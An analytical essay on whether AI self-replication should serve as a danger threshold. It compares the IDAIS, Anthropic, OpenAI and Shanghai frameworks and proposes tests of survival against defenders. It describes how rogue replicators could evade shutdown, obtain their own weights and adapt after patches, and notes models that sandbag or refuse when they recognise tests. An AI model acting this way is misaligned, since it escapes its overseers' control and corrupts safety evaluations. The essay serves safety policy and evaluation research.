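A danger threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a government has promised to act. The promised action matters as much as the level. A false alarm wastes a few weeks of work if the threshold only triggers more tests, but if it halts development, a company can lose its main product and will probably look for reasons to move the threshold. Scientists and AI companies have tried using replication as both kinds of threshold.

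### A red line against exact copies

At an International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) meeting in Beijing in March 2024, scientists from China and the West agreed on a list of red lines. The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is that no AI may be able to copy or improve itself without people's explicit approval and help. This includes making exact copies, so an AI that can copy itself but cannot adapt would still cross the line.

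The line concerns what a system can do, whereas the one on power seeking concerns what a system does. Developers can test an ability before release, which is an advantage, but this ability soon turned out to be common. In the study by Pan and colleagues, eleven systems installed themselves on a second machine. The researchers had approved of the copying but did not help with it. The line requires both approval and help, so on a literal reading those systems had crossed it by March 2025. The smallest of them used models that can run on a personal computer.

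IDAIS wanted governments to register the most advanced models, and wanted a country to get access to global markets only if its regulations kept AI systems from crossing the lines. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account on the website of the research group FAR.AI, reports that Chinese officials responded enthusiastically when the scientists presented the proposal. But the statement is not binding, and a government that enforced the line on copying today would have to ban many models that people have already downloaded.

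The same list has separate red lines against AI systems that can carry out very costly cyberattacks or help design weapons of mass destruction, so IDAIS did not rely on copying to identify every dangerous system.

### How two companies moved away from replication

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, treated ARA as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company replaced the trigger with a "checkpoint" for autonomous abilities. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but would not automatically have to apply them. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company had wanted some threshold while it worked out what the threats were, and had since concluded that ARA, at the level it first had in mind, didn't call for the next set of safeguards.

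The version of the policy that took effect in July 2026 has no threshold for replication. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage, and one concerns AI that automates research. Replication stopped being an automatic trigger in October 2024, sixteen months before the complete rewrite of February 2026. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the October 2024 version, objected that little more than a parenthetical note on autonomous replication was left, so the 2026 rewrite removed at most what remained.

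Anthropic's own researchers warned about AI worms on household devices three months after the July version of the policy took effect. Their warning may be consistent with the policy, which covers only the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. A botnet of television boxes would probably not be that severe.

OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates Tracked Categories, for which the company must have safeguards ready when a model crosses a threshold, from Research Categories, which it only studies. OpenAI split an earlier category, Model Autonomy, into three parts and tracked only one of them, the ability of AI to speed up AI research. Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) became a Research Category, and the only response listed for it is to turn it into a Tracked Category. ARA did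 stay in the framework, whereas OpenAI removed persuasion altogether (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*).

OpenAI defines autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) as the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Despite the word "adaptation", the definition doesn't explicitly require new tactics. A fixed replicator with good enough methods built in could meet it, but only by doing far more damage than any worm has. Even NotPetya caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, at most a twentieth of the financial threshold.

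The definition also excludes harm that depends on abilities OpenAI tracks elsewhere, including cyberattack, so an agent that spread by skilled hacking would presumably count as a cyber danger. ARA then mostly covers agents that rent machines or persuade people to provide them.

OpenAI was still using this framework in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* rated the model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. By then the company had announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition includes conduct that would be extortion or theft if a person did it. It doesn't mention replication, but it would cover a replicator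 that blackmailed people and that nobody could shut down.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory still treats replication as a separate danger. Its February 2026 technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, lists self-replication alongside cyberattack, manipulation, deception and uncontrolled AI research. The report defines self-replication as creating a complete working replica on another machine without human supervision, and does not include adaptation in the definition.

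| Document | Role of replication | Is adaptation required? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS statement, March 2024 | red line, including exact copies | no | proposed registration and limits on market access |
| Anthropic policy, September 2023 | trigger, as part of ARA | yes, by name | stricter safeguards |
| Anthropic policy, October 2024 | part of a wider checkpoint for autonomy | not separately | more tests, faster preparation |
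| Anthropic policy, July 2026 | no threshold | does not apply | nothing specific |
| OpenAI framework, April 2025 | Research Category, as part of ARA | by name; the definition asks for survival and resistance to shutdown | possible promotion to a Tracked Category |
| Shanghai technical report, February 2026 | separate area of risk | no | testing and published results |

The two documents that leave out adaptation, a proposal and a research report, don't oblige a company to do anything when one of its models copies itself. The two companies considered replication and adaptation together, and both later decided that the combination should not automatically trigger safeguards.

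### Benchmark or threat

AI safety researchers disagree about whether ARA was ever meant to describe a danger. Some say it began as a benchmark, a concrete set of abilities that is easier to test than the more dangerous abilities it tends to accompany. They say people later mistook the benchmark for the danger.

The companies' documents partly support this. Anthropic admits that it chose ARA to have some threshold in place while it learned more. Its review of the policy's first year (Anthropic, 2026) describes measuring autonomy with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, which is a test of general ability. If Anthropic had been worried mainly about copying, it would presumably have tested for that. But Kinniment and colleagues also had specific harms in mind, such as large-scale blackmail, so ARA was never purely a benchmark.

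The same critics doubt that ARA is much of a threat. Rogue agents would have to hide from people trying to shut them down while keeping up with AI companies that had far more computing power. If they became rich enough to buy a lot of it, they would attract police attention. Companies will also give millions of other AI agents access to sensitive work, where a disloyal agent could do more damage without having to hide. METR also ranks rogue replication below other threats.

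Others believe the field neglects a serious danger. They argue that if an openly available model could earn enough to pay for its own computers and avoid being shut down, nobody could get rid of it, because one surviving copy could start the spread again. Copies that were better at surviving would become more common, and volunteers would keep making the underlying software smaller and easier to run. They want an international agreement before such models exist, because they doubt governments would react to rogue agents that did little visible harm.

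That argument depends on adaptation. Its supporters expect early replicators that adapt badly to be rather stupid, and they concede that society could probably stop them if they caused enough disruption. The two camps therefore disagree less about fixed replicators than their rhetoric suggests. The second camp also worries that rogue agents would keep improving during a pause in AI development and so undermine the pause, but this doesn't apply to fixed replicators.

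An intermediate position is that ARA is useful for ruling danger out, since an agent that can't rent a server or keep itself running probably can't do much harm alone on the internet. This was a reasonable way to reassure people about the models of 2023. But passing the test is only weak evidence of danger, because a competent software engineer could do the component tasks. Failing it also never showed that a model was safe inside an AI company, where it might have access to the company's code and its next model without needing to survive anywhere else. Now that the best models can do many of the component tasks, developers can seldom use ARA to rule anything out.

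### Two nanofactories

Nanotechnology researchers had a similar argument years earlier. They worried about tiny machines that could build copies of themselves and run out of control, but some concluded that replication was the wrong thing to worry about. Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* makes this point with two imaginary factories.

The Foresight Institute calls self-replication "essentially worthless" as a measure of the risk of accidents or abuse. It bases this on a comparison of two factories that make the same products. The full factory turns simple chemicals such as acetylene into tiny standard blocks, then assembles the blocks into products. The assembler only puts together blocks made elsewhere. It has perhaps a tenth of the full factory's functions, but it is simple enough to be made entirely of blocks, so it could build another assembler. The full factory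 couldn't copy itself unless its designers added perhaps a hundred times as much machinery. Yet a government that wanted to develop advanced nanotechnology would learn much more from the full factory.

The example applies to AI fairly well in one respect. Small models are easier to copy than large ones and fit on more machines, so the systems that replicate most easily will tend to be the least capable. A threshold based on ease of copying would therefore rank models in nearly the reverse order of their danger.

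But the assembler can't get its own blocks. Its owner has to buy them, and can stop the replication by not buying any more. An AI replicator that breaks into computers gets its own supplies. The Foresight Institute would presumably worry more about an assembler that could steal blocks from factories across the country. The example is also about abuse, specifically which machine would be more useful to an ambitious government. It does little to support the claim about accidents, where the ability to replicate could obviously matter. "Essentially worthless" is therefore too strong, even for nanotechnology.

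### The case for replication alone

Replication is easy to recognise because testers can send a query to the new copy and see whether it answers. Other thresholds are much vaguer. Anthropic revised its definition of automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February it wrote that showing a model had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold required more subjective judgement than it would like.

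Still, the result of a replication test depends heavily on what the testers set up. Pan and colleagues gave their agents a machine, whereas Air and colleagues made theirs break into a poorly secured one. Nobody defended either network. A model might pass one test and fail the other, so a law that mentioned only "replication" would leave the difficult decision of what counts as replication to whoever designed the test.

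The ability to replicate also appears early, before an agent can do many worse things. An early warning is valuable if people can use the time, but one that comes too early doesn't help people distinguish between models. Once most good models can install a copy of themselves on a borrowed machine, learning that a new one can do so is no reason to treat it differently from the others.

The best reason to care about replication separately from adaptation is that it takes away the developer's off switch. While a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can stop it there. Once copies run on other people's machines, shutting down those servers no longer stops the model, even if the copies are identical and never learn anything.

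The concern that replication removes the off switch applies mainly to models whose weights are secret. A model that anyone can download already has no single off switch. For a secret model, the important step is getting the weights out of the company, and a model that can install itself on a second machine may be unable to do that. A threshold meant to preserve the off switch should therefore test whether a model can obtain its own weights from behind realistic security. AISI included tasks like this in RepliBench, and models did badly at them.

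### Worms that pass and intruders that don't

The most common objection to a replication threshold is that ordinary worms replicate too, and Slammer would have passed any test of replication. Limiting the threshold to AI doesn't quite solve the problem, because a short conventional script can install a language model on another machine without the model's help, and the Toronto worm partly relied on such tools. Testers can check for this by repeating the test with a fixed script in place of the model. If the script spreads just as well, the model isn't responsible for the replication, and restricting it would achieve little.

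Computer worms make it hard to justify a threshold on replication alone under OpenAI's criteria for a Tracked Category. A danger has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to repair. "New" means that people could not have done the same thing with the tools of 2021. A fixed replicator is measurable, but WannaCry and Conficker existed long before 2021, and patches can usually repair the damage to a network. A replicator that changes tactics by reasoning about obstacles would be new, but nobody has measured how well one does against defenders, so it doesn't currently meet the requirement to be measurable. OpenAI doesn't give this reasoning for autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), but the reasoning is consistent with its description of the threat models as not yet mature.

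The other objection is that dangerous systems may not replicate. OpenAI rated Astra Critical because, with suitable tools and access, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It would not need to copy itself to do this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't copy themselves either, so their attack would not have crossed a threshold that covered only replication.

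This objection rules out using replication as the only threshold, but not as one of several. A threshold for biological weapons, for example, is useful even though it misses cyberattacks.

### Three thresholds and three systems

Three imaginary systems help compare the possible designs. The blackmail worm is a fixed replicator. Conventional code spreads it through one flaw in web server software, and a small model writes threats to the servers' owners. The travelling agent has frozen weights, but each copy reads error messages, looks for other ways in, and passes notes to its successors. The intruder runs on its developer's servers and can break into well-defended networks, but it has never copied itself.

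Ideally, a threshold would lead to strict safeguards for the travelling agent and the intruder. The blackmail worm could also do a lot of harm, but it would spread just as fast without its model, so the right response would be patches and backups rather than strict rules for the model.

| Threshold | Blackmail worm | Travelling agent | Intruder | Typical false alarms | Typical misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
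| Replication alone | crossed | crossed | not crossed, unless testers supply the weights | agents that only do routine installation work | skilled attackers that work from one place |
| Replication plus adaptation | not crossed | crossed | not crossed | agents that cope with unfamiliar machines but would lose to defenders | fixed worms on neglected devices; agents that seldom adapt |
| Survival against defenders | depends on the defenders | probably crossed, but nobody has tested it | not crossed once its developer shuts it down | agents tested against weak defenders | slow spreaders; harm done before suppression |

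A threshold based on replication alone would cover both the blackmail worm and the travelling agent, although only one of them will look for another way in after a patch. It would also cover an ordinary coding agent. An agent that installs an open model on a new server at an engineer's request performs much the same steps as the agents in Pan and colleagues' study. The two cases differ in whether the server's owner agrees, which a test of ability can't detect.

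Whether the intruder passes depends on an arbitrary choice by the testers, which is whether to give it its own weights. With the weights, it would pass, because installing a model is probably easier than breaking into a well-defended network. If the weights stayed locked up, it would fail, and the test would mostly have measured the company's security.

A threshold of replication plus adaptation would separate the blackmail worm from the travelling agent. Testers could let a system spread, patch the flaw it had used, and see whether later copies found another. This would be a better test than running it on a variety of machines, because a system that can handle unfamiliar hardware may still be unable to cope with an opponent.

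The result would depend on the scaffold, however. In the Shanghai researchers' tests on hacking puzzles, models often succeeded on the first try or not at all, and seldom corrected their approach after an error. The Toronto worm did change its approach, even with a small model, because its scaffold made up for the model's weaknesses. Testers who used a simple scaffold might classify a model as unable to adapt, and someone else could then show that it adapts with a better scaffold.

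This design also fails to cover a worm that can't adapt but spreads among devices that nobody patches. Mozi has shown no sign of adapting, and it was still infecting thousands of devices a day in 2025. A developer might reasonably decide that such a worm isn't its responsibility, but a government responsible for household internet connections shouldn't.

**Survival against defenders** comes closest to what people worry about. In such a test, defenders would receive a captured copy, as they would in a real outbreak, and would patch systems, filter traffic and clean infected machines while the copies tried to survive. The parts of this test already exist. The Shanghai researchers argue that tests of autonomous hacking should examine how an agent copes with countermeasures, and they have built a system in which attacking and defending AI agents compete repeatedly so that the defenders learn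 to repair flaws. However, the only defender in their replication test is the automated process that shuts services down.

Whether a replicator survives depends on both the replicator and its defenders. The replicator in the earlier worked example dies out if defenders clean 30 percent of infected machines a day, but infects nearly the whole pool if they clean 2 percent and owners never patch. A pass or fail result would therefore mean little without a description of the defence. Reporting the cleaning rate at which the population stops growing, about 25 percent a day in that example, would be more informative. Testers could measure this rate again after patching the first flaw. For the blackmail worm, the rate would collapse, because patched machines are closed to every copy. For the travelling agent, it would fall and might then recover, and the size of the recovery would directly measure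 how much adaptation helps.

Short tests would miss slow replicators. The quiet replicator described earlier, which copies itself every ten days, would grow from one copy to only about twelve in a thirty-day test, even if defenders did no better than in the original example. The noisy replicator would fill any test network in that time, although the quiet one is harder to suppress.

Rare escapes are a worse problem because a test would probably miss them. Suppose testers run 1,000 copies for thirty days, and a copy finds a lasting way past the defence once in 100,000 copy-days. The testers would have only about a 26 percent chance of seeing it happen. In the earlier example, where defenders began shrinking an outbreak when it reached 10,000 machines, an agent with the same ability had an 87 percent chance of escaping. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing an escape, the testers would have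 to run the 1,000 copies for about 300 days, and by then the developer would probably have released another model.

A model might also behave differently because it recognises the test. If it does worse than it could as a result, OpenAI calls this sandbagging, and proposes either finding ways to draw out the model's full ability or assuming the worst plausible result. If a replicator recognised a survival test and refused to continue, as some models did in AISI's tests, the defenders would appear to have won.

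### Using a cheap test to decide when to run an expensive one

A survival test is slow and needs skilled defenders, so no developer could run it on every model. Replication tests take little effort but produce many false alarms. The obvious solution is to give the survival test only to models that can copy themselves onto a machine they have not been given, and to require strict safeguards only for those that show they can survive. A false alarm from the replication test would then take some time and money to check but would not stop a release.

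Anthropic's checkpoint of October 2024 was close to this arrangement, since reaching it led to more tests and faster preparation, but it did not specify a contest with defenders. Anthropic later removed it, which suggests a general weakness of checkpoints. Because they require little, they are easy to accept, but a company can also remove one without much protest.

Testing before release matters more for open models than for models whose weights stay private. A developer that keeps the weights private can withdraw a model if it discovers a problem after release. Once people have downloaded the weights, defenders can still learn from a bad result in a survival test what to prepare for, but nobody can recall the model. Both tests would therefore have to come before an open model is published. The testers should also try several scaffolds, including one that passes notes between copies, because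 the people who download the model will try them too.

The intruder still needs its own threshold. IDAIS and OpenAI both have one for cyberattacks, and neither depends on whether the attacker makes copies. Anthropic's sabotage threshold covers another kind of system that doesn't need to copy itself, a trusted AI with extensive access to sensitive information or equipment. With thresholds like these, a replication test doesn't have to identify every dangerous AI, so its designers can concentrate on whether anyone could still shut the copies down.
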